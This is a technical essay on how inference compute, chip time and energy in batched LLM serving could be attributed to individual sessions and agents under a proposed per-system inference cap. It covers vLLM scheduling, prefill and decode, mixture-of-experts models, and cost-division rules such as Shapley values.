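# Attributing batched inference compute to individual AI sessions and agents

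## What a cap on inference compute would have to measure

Inference is the computation an AI model performs when people use it, as opposed to the computation used to train it. Most rules about AI computation concern training. A per-system cap would legally limit how many arithmetic operations per second one AI system may use during inference. To enforce a cap, a company or regulator has to attribute the work on a given set of chips to individual systems. This is awkward for commercial AI services, where the same chips serve thousands of customers at once.

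### How a language model produces text

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Its input and output text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass runs the input through the whole network and computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software then picks one of those tokens.

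A language model answers a prompt in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, many tokens together. During decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, with a forward pass for each, and each new token joins the input for the next pass. Each token depends on all the text before it, so a model that stored nothing would have to reprocess that text at every pass. Serving software avoids this with a KV cache, which stores intermediate results, known as keys and values, for every token already processed. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 200-token answer, the model processes 1,199 tokens in total with the cache and 219,900 without it. One therefore can't tell how much computation an answer took without knowing how the server ran the model.

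Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication on a chip. FLOP/s is the number of these per second, though people often write both as "FLOPS". In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, used 560 trillion FLOP for each token it generated. At seven tokens a second, which he takes as enough to keep up with human thought, that comes to roughly 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Newer chips and software do comparable work with about a tenth of that.

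A request is one call to a model, in which the model receives a prompt and returns an output. A session is a series of requests that belong to one conversation or task. An agent is a program in which a model acts over many requests toward a goal, sometimes directing other agents. Someone who asks a chatbot a single question makes a session of one request. A coding agent that reads files, edits them and runs tests may make hundreds of requests without further input from the user, and it may start helper agents that make their own. The chips process only requests, so any record of which session or agent a request belongs to is kept in the software above them.

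### Aguirre's cap

Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, wants governments to prevent the development of AI that exceeds human experts across the board. He would limit inference as well as training because computation at the time of use also increases capability. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 make many passes over a problem before they answer. He estimates that o3 used 10^21 to 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose questions take a competent person 10 to 100 seconds. To match human speed, o3 would have needed something like 10^20 FLOP/s. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly warned in comments on a California policy report that as inference scaling grows, models below a fixed compute threshold may come to merit regulation.

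In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre asks every jurisdiction that hosts AI systems to set hard limits on the compute rate of model outputs, initially 10^20 FLOP/s, and on the total compute that goes into any output, initially 10^27 FLOP. Regulators could adjust both limits. The duties would fall on the companies that create and host models, not on their users.

Reporting would start far below the cap. A body such as NIST, the US standards agency, would first write a technical standard. Companies would then use it to tell a regulator the FLOP used to train and operate every model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s. At first, well-documented, good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough. Later phases would require more, up to total FLOP and FLOP/s figures attached to each model output and cryptographically attested, meaning that the hardware signs the figures in a way outsiders can check. Aguirre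 also wants estimates of the marginal energy and money spent on each output. Under his liability scheme, a developer could escape the strictest liability by showing, with a credible estimate of the model's maximum inference rate, that the model runs below some threshold at least ten times lower than the cap.

A standard would have to fix the arithmetic precision before anyone could attribute compute to sessions or agents, because a chip's FLOP/s depends on precision. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 FLOP/s corresponds very roughly to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 100 of its newer B200s, but the two figures assume different precisions. The H100 figure implies 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is about right for 16-bit arithmetic, the precision on which Aguirre proposes to standardize. The B200 figure implies 10^16, which the chip reaches only at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, a B200 reaches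 about a quarter of that, so the threshold is closer to 400 chips.

Aguirre concedes that compute is a crude proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He also cites evidence from image recognition that the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year, which would quickly make any fixed limit obsolete. He is more confident that compute can be counted, arguing that it lends itself to audit "with relatively little ambiguity once good rules for doing so are developed". That seems fair for a training run, since one company uses one cluster for one purpose over weeks or months, but the same reasoning does not apply to inference on a busy commercial service.

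### What is proposed and what is in force

Aguirre's cap is a proposal, and neither the United States nor the European Union limits the FLOP/s that an AI system may use while it runs. The nearest precedent in US policy was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second for training. The cluster threshold equals Aguirre's cap, but it applied to the capacity of a whole cluster and required only reporting. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but it counts the total used in training.

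As their sponsors and the press describe them, none of the many newer proposals to restrict AI compute or speed would cap a system's inference rate, though several use the phrase "speed limit". The closest in wording is a California bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Attorney General Rob Bonta and state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) has "speed limits" in its headline. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving companies may devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also make companies wait before using new models internally to train others. The state's emergency services office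 would review both limits every quarter. The bill follows Governor Gavin Newsom's November recommendations, which, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), include a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses "speed limit" in yet another sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists speed limits among five principles for legislation, and a passage from it quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) shows that he means a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Enforcing this limit would not require counting FLOPs.

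Other researchers propose limits on how a company divides its chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) would have each company log every workload in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour) and publish audited totals, and would then shrink the share that goes to research on making models more capable. Of the 2026 proposals, this log comes closest to attribution. An entry for customer inference would include the type of chip, the time window, the model, the number of tokens and the API key, which identifies the customer's account. But the log records chip time, not operations, and the limit applies to the company as a whole. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes further and suggests a minimum, rather than a cap, on the share of compute used to serve outside customers, for example 70%.

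The proposals in Congress target kinds of AI. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to a CNBC report cited in Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has unveiled one that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would give the government access to frontier models for testing. It defines those models by capability, not by a fixed compute threshold, according to the law firm King & Spalding's briefing *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list current to August 3, shows only one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate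 images published without consent.

A state might have more room to cap inference than to limit development. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a June 2026 discussion draft covered in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models but let them keep their rules on deployment and use. A limit on how fast a deployed system runs looks like a rule on use, while California's cap on self-improvement looks like a rule on development. The draft is not law, and a court might classify either limit differently.

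### What the definitions require

A legislature that adopted Aguirre's cap would need a definition of the quantity being capped. In *Compute accounting technical details*, Aguirre starts his definition with the "compute causal graph" of an output, which is all the digital computations whose results, if changed, could change that output. The test is conservative, so an earlier computation with a physical path to the output counts unless there is clear reason to think the output is independent of it. The graph includes inference, training, and data preparation. If another AI produced some of the data, the graph also includes that AI's computation, and so on back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. Trial models that people discard on their own judgment do not count.

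Output Compute is all the compute in that graph, including training. The Inference Compute Rate is the rate at which Output Compute changes across a series of outputs. Aguirre restates it as the compute used to produce the next output divided by the time between the two outputs.

These two versions of the rate agree only in some cases. Suppose a model took T operations to train, its first answer took a, and its second took b. If the second answer builds on the first, Output Compute goes from T + a to T + a + b. The training term drops out and the change is b, which matches the work the chips did. If the second answer goes to a different user and doesn't build on the first, Output Compute goes from T + a to T + b. The change is then b − a, which may be zero or negative even though the chips did b operations. So the "series of outputs" has to be a chain in which each output feeds the next,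 something like a session. Even then, a long new message from the user between answers is arguably a significant change to the input, which would break the chain. The definition fits an agent working alone much better than it fits a chat, and Aguirre is most worried about agents.

The compute rate also depends on what counts as one output. At GPT-4's 560 trillion FLOP per token, ignoring the prompt, writing a 500-token answer in 10 seconds takes 2.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s if each token counts as an output. If the whole answer counts as one output and the user requests a new one every 100 seconds, the rate is a tenth of that.

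Aguirre approximates the Inference Compute Rate of a single network doing inference at a steady rate as the total speed of the cluster that runs it. This is right if the cluster produces one stream of outputs, because all the computation between one output and the next goes into the next. It is wrong for individual users of a commercial service, where one forward pass typically processes tokens for many requests. If a cluster of 1,000 H100s serves 2,000 conversations, the approximation assigns each conversation 10^18 FLOP/s, which is exactly the reporting threshold. An even split would assign each 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 2,000 times less. The approximation can also be too low, since an agent may spread its helpers over several clusters, so that no single cluster's speed accounts for all the compute the agent uses.

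Aguirre is inconsistent about what the cap applies to. The main provision limits the compute rate of "AI model outputs". Earlier in the same chapter, the limit applies to an AI system, meaning connected neural networks plus other software, and a table of risk tiers in the appendices prohibits any model that exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. These would be very different laws. Under the limit on models, one that needs as much compute to run as GPT-4 would break the cap once about 25,000 people were using it at reading speed, even though none of them had a fast or dangerous system. The hardware controls he describes, such as restricting which chips may connect to which, act on clusters. They can guarantee that no session exceeds the speed of the cluster it runs on, but they cannot measure how much of that speed a session used.

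Replacing the cluster figure with a number for one session or agent requires settling three questions that the phrase "compute used" combines. The first is which operations the chips performed for this request. The second is how to divide the work that several requests share, such as fetching the model's weights from memory once for the whole batch. The third is whose computation could have affected this output. The causal graph represents this, though it is debatable whether the graph should include unrelated requests that happened to share the batch.

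Different ways of attributing compute can give very different totals for the same session. Suppose a company's chatbot opens every conversation with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, and the server processes them once in the morning and reuses the KV cache for 1,000 customers during the day. Counting only the operations performed during an afternoon customer's session assigns that customer none of the morning's work. An equal split assigns a thousandth of it. Counting everything in the causal graph assigns all of it, because different instructions could have produced a different answer.

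## How one forward pass serves many requests, and how to count each one's operations

The operations that chips perform for one request are the easiest to count of the things "compute used" might cover. This is true even when a server runs hundreds of requests through the same forward pass, because batching keeps each request's additions and multiplications separate. The count still depends on how the server runs, so it helps to follow one request through a server.

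### From the waiting queue to the finished answer

A serving engine, the program that runs a model on a provider's chips, has to bring the model's weights from memory to the chips' arithmetic units on every forward pass. This takes the same time whether the pass serves one request or several hundred. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models this for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. Reading the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds per pass. With 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, the rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 requests at once. Beyond that, arithmetic is the bottleneck and larger batches don't increase output.

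Early servers used static batching, in which a group of requests starts together and new requests wait until the whole group has finished. Many also added meaningless filler tokens, called padding, to the shorter prompts until all prompts had the same length. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. During prefill, the energy per real prompt token rose as the batch grew, while the energy per computed token, including padding, stayed flat, so padding tokens used as much energy as real ones. Padding also complicates attribution, because a short request needs extra computation only because it was batched with a longer one.

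Continuous batching lets requests join and leave the batch between forward passes. According to Hao AI Lab (2025), a research group at the University of California San Diego, the technique came from Orca, a 2022 research system, and became popular through vLLM, an open-source engine that appeared in 2023. As of August 2025, vLLM ran in a loop, and each step chose the requests, ran one forward pass and processed the results (Gordic, *Inside vLLM*).

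A new request goes into a waiting queue. Each step has a token budget, the largest number of tokens it may process. The scheduler first takes the requests that are already running, and a request in decode normally uses one token of the budget. It then admits waiting requests, usually in order of arrival, until the budget is full. If a prompt doesn't fit in the remaining budget, the scheduler splits it into pieces and spreads them over several steps, alongside the decode tokens of other requests. This is called chunked prefill, and according to vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* it is now on by default wherever possible. The same guide gives 2,048 tokens as an example of a small budget, which keeps the delay between output tokens short, and recommends more than 8,192 for the highest total output.

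Chunking matters because a long prompt slows every request in the step. In *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed steps of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on an H100. A step that only decoded took 6.7 milliseconds, and a step that also processed a 7,142-token prompt in one piece took 158 milliseconds.

For each forward pass, vLLM joins all the scheduled tokens into one sequence. Position numbers and masks ensure that each token can draw only on earlier tokens of its own request, so the engine needs no padding. After the pass, the engine picks one new token for every request whose prompt is finished. The step that finishes a prompt therefore also produces the first token of the answer, and a request with a 500-token answer produces tokens in exactly 500 steps. When a request reaches a stop token or its length limit, the engine returns the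 answer and frees the request's KV cache memory.

### Why each request's arithmetic stays separate

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In each layer, the chips multiply a table with one row for each token in the batch by a table of weights. If the token table has N rows and P columns and the weight table has P rows and M columns, the product takes 2NPM operations, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*. There are N × M results, and each needs P multiplications and about as many additions. Since the weight table has P × M entries, each token takes two operations per weight.

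The result for each row depends only on that row and the weights. When another request joins the batch, the first table gets longer and the chips do more work, but the number of operations on the existing rows doesn't change.

Operations grow with the batch, but only some memory traffic does. Fergus Finn's *How fast can an LLM go?* splits the data that a matrix multiplication moves into input rows, results and weights, and only the first two grow with the batch. For example, multiplying one token from each of three users by an 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix takes 403 million operations, 134 million for each user, but the chips read the matrix's roughly 67 million weights once for all three. The hardware doesn't assign that read to any user, so any division of it is a convention.

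Attention, the part of the model in which a token draws on the text before it, can be divided among requests just as cleanly. It multiplies numbers computed for the current token by the keys and values in the KV cache, which belong to the same request as the token.

### The cost of one token

A weight that the model uses to process a given token is an active parameter for that token. In dense models, the simplest design, every weight is active for every token. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token for its weights.

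That rule leaves out a few small things. The embedding table, which converts each input token into a list of numbers, requires a lookup but no multiplication, so Finn excludes it. The output table, which turns the model's final state into probabilities for the next token, does require multiplication, but vLLM applies it only at the last position of each request in the step, so it isn't applied to most prompt tokens. Neither table matters much for large models. In a 16-billion-parameter model that How To Scale Your Model uses as an exercise, each holds under 1% of the weights.

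Attention matters more, because its cost grows with the length of the context, meaning all the text that precedes the token. For every earlier token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each number in that token's key and again for each number in its value. In a conventional design where D numbers represent each token, this comes to 4D FLOP per layer for each earlier token. With the usual proportions between the parts of a layer, How To Scale Your Model derives a simple ratio:

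attention FLOP ÷ weight FLOP = context length ÷ 8D

In a large model D is around 8,000, so attention takes as many operations as the weights once the context reaches roughly 64,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens it adds under 2%, which is small enough to ignore. For an agent that carries 200,000 tokens of code and notes, each new token takes about four times as many operations as the weights alone would.

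The ratio holds only for conventional attention, which many recent models have modified. Kimi K2.6 stores a compressed KV cache and computes attention directly on the compressed form during decode. Epoch AI calculates that this roughly quadruples attention FLOP per token compared with a conventional model of the same shape, while greatly reducing memory traffic. Prefill normally uses the uncompressed form, so this model's attention formula differs between the two phases. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 instead reduce attention compute by replacing three out of four attention layers with a type whose operations per token don't grow with context.

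For closed models, outsiders don't know which design applies. Epoch AI also measured how long several commercial models take to start answering prompts of up to 900,000 tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, another 10,000 tokens of prompt added 0.07 seconds at a length of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, they added 0.13 seconds at both lengths. These are times, not operation counts, but the difference is hard to explain unless the two companies handle long contexts differently. Versions of the same product can differ too. The part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt length was 59% smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol. Only the provider can supply the right attention formula, and it has to do so for each version of each model.

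A counting standard would also need conventions for irrelevant token pairs and for numerical precision. During prefill, a token may draw only on tokens before it, so half of the possible pairs of prompt tokens are irrelevant. Software can skip these pairs, but if it computes them and masks the results, the attention count for the prompt doubles. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit arithmetic for the weights and 8-bit arithmetic for attention, so a single FLOP total for a token mixes the two. A rule based on 16-bit operations, as Aguirre proposes, would need a conversion rate.

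### Three requests in one batch

Suppose a dense model has 100 billion active parameters and the scheduler's budget is 4,000 tokens per step. Request A has a 1,000-token prompt and gets a 500-token answer. Request B has a 6,000-token prompt and gets a 100-token answer. Both are waiting when the engine starts. Request C, with a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, arrives during the first step.

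In step 1, the token budget covers A's whole prompt and the first 3,000 tokens of B's. In step 2, A decodes one token, B processes the rest of its prompt, and C's whole prompt fits in the remaining budget. From step 3 on, every request is decoding. B finishes after step 101, C after step 301 and A after step 500. The table counts only operations that use the weights, at 0.2 trillion FLOP per token.

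| Step | A (trillion FLOP per step) | B (trillion FLOP per step) | C (trillion FLOP per step) | Whole batch (trillion FLOP per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 600 | – | 800 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 600 | 40 | 640.2 |
| 3 to 101 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 102 to 301 | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 302 to 500 | 0.2 | – | – | 0.2 |
| **Total over all steps** | **299.8** | **1,219.8** | **99.8** | **1,619.4** |

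A request with p prompt tokens and d output tokens puts a total of p + d − 1 tokens through the model, because the engine never feeds the last output token back in. That is 1,499 tokens for A, 6,099 for B and 499 for C.

Attention adds little here. If D is 8,192, a conventional model of this size has about 93 layers, and attention takes roughly 3 million FLOP for each earlier token. Summed over all of B's tokens, with the irrelevant pairs skipped, attention adds about 57 trillion FLOP, or 4.7%. It adds 1.1% to A and 0.4% to C. With a 200,000-token prompt, the same sum would add about 150%.

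Chunking doesn't change these totals. The number of attention operations for a prompt grows with the square of its length, and a chunk takes the difference between the squares of its end and start positions. B's first chunk takes 3,000², or 9 million units, and its second takes 6,000² − 3,000², or 27 million. The 3,000² terms cancel in the sum, leaving the 36 million units that an unbroken prompt would have taken. Luo and colleagues use the same cancellation in their energy formula. A different budget would have moved B's operations to other steps without changing their number.

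Chunking and batching do affect the rate, which a per-system cap would limit. B's first token took 1,200 trillion FLOP, and each later one took 0.2 trillion. If each token counts as an output in Aguirre's definition, the compute used to calculate the rate falls by a factor of 6,000 from the first token to the second.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while decode mostly waits for data from memory, so many providers consider running them on different chips. In this arrangement, called disaggregation, one group of machines processes the prompt and sends the KV cache to another group, which generates the answer. For an 8,000-token prompt to Kimi K2.6, the cache is about 280 megabytes. Sending it takes time and energy but no floating-point operations.

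Sources disagree on how widely disaggregation is used. Hao AI Lab, which designed an early version called DistServe, wrote in November 2025 that almost every production-grade serving framework now runs on it. Mitra, Borkar and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia wrote in *Beyond the Buzz* that its large-scale deployment "remains limited" because it is hard to configure and coordinate. I think both can be true, since software often supports a feature long before most operators use it. Meta's engineers wrote in a post for PyTorch that they built it into the company's own serving system and got faster responses. Mitra and colleagues found that it helps most with large models and prompt-heavy traffic. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Disaggregated Large Language Model Serving for Performance and Energy Implications*, tested it on a server with two older Nvidia A100 chips and found that the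 benefit depended on the load and on how the cache moved between chips.

Splitting prefill and decode across machines changes where the operations happen but not how many there are. In the example, 1,200 of B's 1,219.8 trillion FLOP would fall on the prefill machines. A meter that covered only the decode machines would record 19.8 trillion for B and 99.8 trillion for A, so A would appear to use five times as much compute as B, when B used four times as much as A. The provider therefore needs a request ID that follows the request from one group of machines to the other.

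Some developers want to go further and put attention on one kind of chip and the rest of each layer on another. Each token's operations would then be split between two machines, and the count would have to include both parts.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer has many small blocks of weights, called experts, instead of one big block, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. The parameters active for each token are therefore far fewer than the total. *The 1/W Law* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, and an estimated 37 billion out of 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3. Applying the rule of two FLOP per weight to the total would overstate Qwen's operations by a factor of about 11 and DeepSeek's by about 18.

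In the usual mixture-of-experts design, each token uses a fixed number of equal-sized experts, so a request's operation count doesn't depend on which experts the router picks. The 100-billion-parameter example therefore applies unchanged to such a model with, say, a trillion total weights and 100 billion active per token.

The router's choice of experts affects which weights a step must read. Chen and colleagues assume that a step reads only the active parameters, while Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it has to read all the parameters. Pope's claim is closer to the truth for a busy server, because different tokens use different experts. If a layer has 256 experts and each token goes to 8 of them at random, a step with 100 tokens uses about 96% of the experts. The provider would need a log of the router's choices to divide these reads among requests,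 but it can count FLOP without one.

Some operations in these models serve no request. When several copies of the engine share the expert layers, they have to run their steps in unison. Gordic explains that if one copy has no requests while another does, the idle copy runs a dummy step so that the others don't stall. The chips perform real operations in that step, but the requests' token counts don't include them.

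### Several fine-tuned variants in one batch

Providers often serve many customized versions of one model. If a customer's version has its own complete set of weights, its requests can't share a matrix multiplication with other customers' requests. That version is a separate model with its own batches, and the count works as before.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which vLLM supports, keeps the base weights the same for every variant and adds a pair of small matrices, called an adapter, beside some of the large ones. A batch can then mix variants, because all rows go through the shared base weights and each row also goes through its own adapter. For a D by D weight matrix, an adapter of rank r has one D by r matrix and one r by D matrix. It adds 4Dr FLOP per token to the base matrix's 2D², a relative increase of 2r/D.

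In the example, suppose A uses an adapter of rank 16, B one of rank 64 and C none. With D at 8,192, the adapters add at most 0.4% to A's count and 1.6% to B's, or about 1 trillion and 19 trillion FLOP. They add nothing to C's, since the extra arithmetic happens only on the rows that use an adapter. If an engine stored every adapter at the largest allowed rank and filled the rest with zeros, A would do as much adapter work per token as B, and the count should use the stored rank. In either case, a provider that ignored adapters of these sizes would be off by less than 2%.

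### How exact the count is, and what the provider must log

A provider can compute exactly how many operations each request used from the model's design and a record of what went through the model, under whatever conventions a standard sets for masking and precision. It doesn't need to know which other requests were in the batch.

The record has to come from the engine, not the customer's bill. A bill lists prompt and output tokens, which would have been enough for A, B and C. But those counts give the wrong number of operations when the engine reuses earlier work, discards tokens it has computed, or repeats work. The engine repeats work when the chips run out of memory for KV caches. By default, vLLM then preempts some requests, deleting their caches and recomputing them once there is room.

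Suppose this happens to B after it has produced 50 tokens, and none of its cache survives. The engine has to process 6,049 tokens again, which takes another 1,210 trillion FLOP and almost doubles B's total. B's answer and bill don't change. A plain count includes these operations because the chips performed them for B, even though they happened because other users had filled the memory. A company near a cap would probably argue that it shouldn't have to count them, so whoever writes the standard should settle this in advance.

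For each step, the provider would log the number of tokens each request had, the request's ID, whether the tokens were prefill or decode, their starting position in the context, the model version and any adapter. To compute totals, it needs to keep only two running sums per request, one of the tokens processed and one of the context lengths at which the engine processed them. It would keep separate sums for prefill and decode if the attention formula differs between them.

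Calculating a request's FLOP/s also requires the start and end time of each step, and a step's duration depends on the whole batch. A decoding request does 0.2 trillion FLOP in a step regardless of what else the step contains. If a long prompt lengthens the step from 6.7 to 158 milliseconds, as in Luo and colleagues' measurement, the FLOP/s of every decoding request in that step drops 24-fold.

Keeping such a log adds little overhead. To attribute energy, Luo and colleagues built a ledger that hooks into vLLM's scheduler and adds an entry for every request at every step, without any change to the engine. With a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, the ledger took 47 microseconds per step, or 0.7% of the average step time, and slowed the service by no more than 0.3%, which is within the normal variation between runs. The relative overhead should be smaller for larger models because their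 steps take longer.

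## Dividing the costs that requests share: chip time, energy and idle capacity

A request's operation count misses much of the chip time and energy used to serve it. While a chip waits for weights to arrive from memory, it does almost no arithmetic, but time passes and the chip draws power. Some proposals need these quantities. Aguirre wants companies to estimate the marginal energy and money behind each output, and Dean and Larsen's workload log records chip time. Unlike operations, some chip time and energy is shared among many requests, so a company or regulator has to choose a rule for dividing it.

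### Why operations, chip time and energy give different shares

Generating one token with Qwen2.5-7B takes about 14 billion FLOP, and Luo and colleagues timed a decode-only step on an H100 at 6.7 milliseconds. If the step serves one request, the chip runs at about 2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 0.2% of its 16-bit peak, and spends nearly all of that time reading weights. Aguirre's shortcut, which takes the hardware's full speed as the system's rate, would overstate this request's rate almost 500-fold.

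Prefill uses much more of the same chip's computing capacity. The step with the 7,142-token prompt performed roughly 10^14 FLOP in 158 milliseconds, about two thirds of the chip's peak rate. The lone decode step takes about 300 times as much chip time per operation. *LLMVisor*, by Jin, Liu and colleagues, describes prefill as compute-bound and decode as memory-bound for this reason. It cites an earlier measurement in which GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, used 0.4% of an A100's computing units when serving one request at a time. A larger batch narrows the gap between decode and prefill because more requests share the weight read.

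A chip draws static power at all times and dynamic power in proportion to its activity, so its energy use is not exactly proportional to either operations or time. A chip that mostly waits for memory still draws static power while doing little work. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 46 AI models on H100 and B200 chips and found that larger batches can cut the energy per token three- to fivefold.

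Qwen 3 32B, one of the models measured, ran two workloads on a single B200. An average chat response had 627 tokens and used 95 joules (J), while an average answer to a hard problem had 7,035 tokens and used 2,192 J. The long answers had 11 times as many tokens but used 23 times the energy, mainly because their KV caches filled the chip's memory and cut the largest possible batch from 512 requests to 128.

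Lower precision doesn't reliably save energy. In batches of 8 to 16 requests, Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit versions of models used more energy than 16-bit versions in all seven comparisons, by up to 56%. In batches of 65 to 256, the 8-bit versions used less in 11 of 12 comparisons. The number of chips also matters. When Luo and colleagues spread models over two or four H100s, each step ran 1.4 to 2.2 times faster, but the same work used 18% to 40% more energy. So measured energy can't replace an operation count unless one also knows the batch size, the precision and the number of chips.

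### Standby machines and Google's figure per prompt

Providers also keep machines running in case demand jumps or other machines fail. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, included this idle capacity when they calculated that the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. The active AI chips used 0.14 Wh of that, and the processors and memory in the same machines used 0.06 Wh. Idle machines used 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other data center overhead together used another 0.02 Wh.

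For each model behind the app, the researchers multiplied the power of every machine assigned to it by the hours that machine was assigned, then scaled the result up for overhead. They divided this energy by the number of prompts the model received over a day or longer to get its average energy per prompt. Next they ranked the models by this average and counted prompts along the ranking until they reached the middle one. They used the average for the model that served that prompt as the figure for the median prompt.

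The 0.24 Wh is therefore one model's average, and the energy of individual prompts was not metered. Suppose a model answers 99 short prompts at 0.1 Wh each and one long prompt at 10.1 Wh. Its average is 0.2 Wh, and if the middle prompt went to this model, the method would report 0.2 Wh as the median even though 99 of the model's 100 prompts used half that. Elsworth and colleagues preferred a median because a few prompts, those with many tokens or sent to lightly used models, consume a disproportionate amount of energy. Those are the prompts that would most need to be measured to enforce a cap.

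The same paper gives a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh. Counting only the active chips lowers 0.24 Wh to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the 10% of data centers with the lowest energy per prompt lowers that to 0.10 Wh. Across the fleet, active chips thus use 40% more energy per prompt on average than in the best data centers. Energy per prompt also changes over time for reasons unrelated to the prompt. For the median prompt, it fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and the researchers credit a factor of 1.4 of that to fuller use of the machines.

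Google's method divides the energy used by a model's idle machines equally among all prompts to that model. One could instead divide it in proportion to each prompt's active energy, or assign it to users at peak hours, since companies keep spare machines largely for peaks. No measurement can show which division is correct. The choice does not affect a count of operations, because idle machines perform none, but it would change any figure for energy or chip time.

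Laboratory studies also disagree about whether to count the idle power of a chip that is serving requests. *Request-Level Energy Attribution for Batched LLM Serving* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the JouleShare measurement system, subtracts idle power from every reading on the grounds that it doesn't depend on which requests run. Three months later, Luo and largely the same colleagues published *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches*, whose method, StepSplit, counts the idle power that chips draw during steps and leaves out only the gaps between requests. Idle power made up 24% to 46% of the energy they divided, so up to nearly half of a request's energy can depend on whether the researcher counts it.

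### Rules for dividing the energy of one batch

Suppose a regulator has settled the boundary and a meter gives the total energy of a batch. The rule most like today's prices divides that total among requests in proportion to their tokens. Prompt and output tokens count the same in the JouleShare paper, while in the StepSplit paper an output token counts as five prompt tokens, in line with OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices. The provider already has the token counts, so the rule needs no further data.

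Under a second rule, the provider runs each request alone, measures its energy use and divides the batch's total energy in proportion. This accounts for the difference between prefill and decode, but the provider has to serve every request twice. It also assigns too much energy to short requests, because a request run alone uses all the energy needed to read the model's weights at each step, while in the batch it would share most of those steps with other requests.

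One can also divide by time, splitting the chip's power at each instant equally among the requests then running. Jin and colleagues propose a finer version, which predicts how long a step will take from what each request does in it:

step time = β + a₁ × (tokens processed) + a₂ × (earlier tokens read from the KV cache) + a₃ × (squared prompt lengths) + a₄ × (a term for batch size)

Their software fits the coefficients in short test runs, separately for prefill and decode. Every term except β breaks down by request, so a request's share is the sum of its terms. β covers costs that a step incurs once, such as reading the weights, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide it. In tests on three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, the error in predicted decode time stayed under about 6% for 90% of steps, against 21% for a formula based on tokens alone. Those errors are for whole steps, and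 the researchers had no independent measurement of each request's share to compare with.

The fourth rule is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide joint costs that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. It charges each participant its average added cost over all the orders in which the participants could join. For a batch of N requests, where v(S) is the energy of serving only the requests in a group S, the share of request i is:

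φᵢ = (1/N!) × the sum, over all N! orders, of [v(requests before i, plus i) − v(requests before i)]

The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a shared cost that has the following four properties. The shares add up to the total cost. Two requests get equal shares if they add the same cost to every group of requests that contains neither of them. A request that adds no cost to any group gets a share of zero. If the cost is the sum of two separate costs, each request's share is the sum of its shares of the two.

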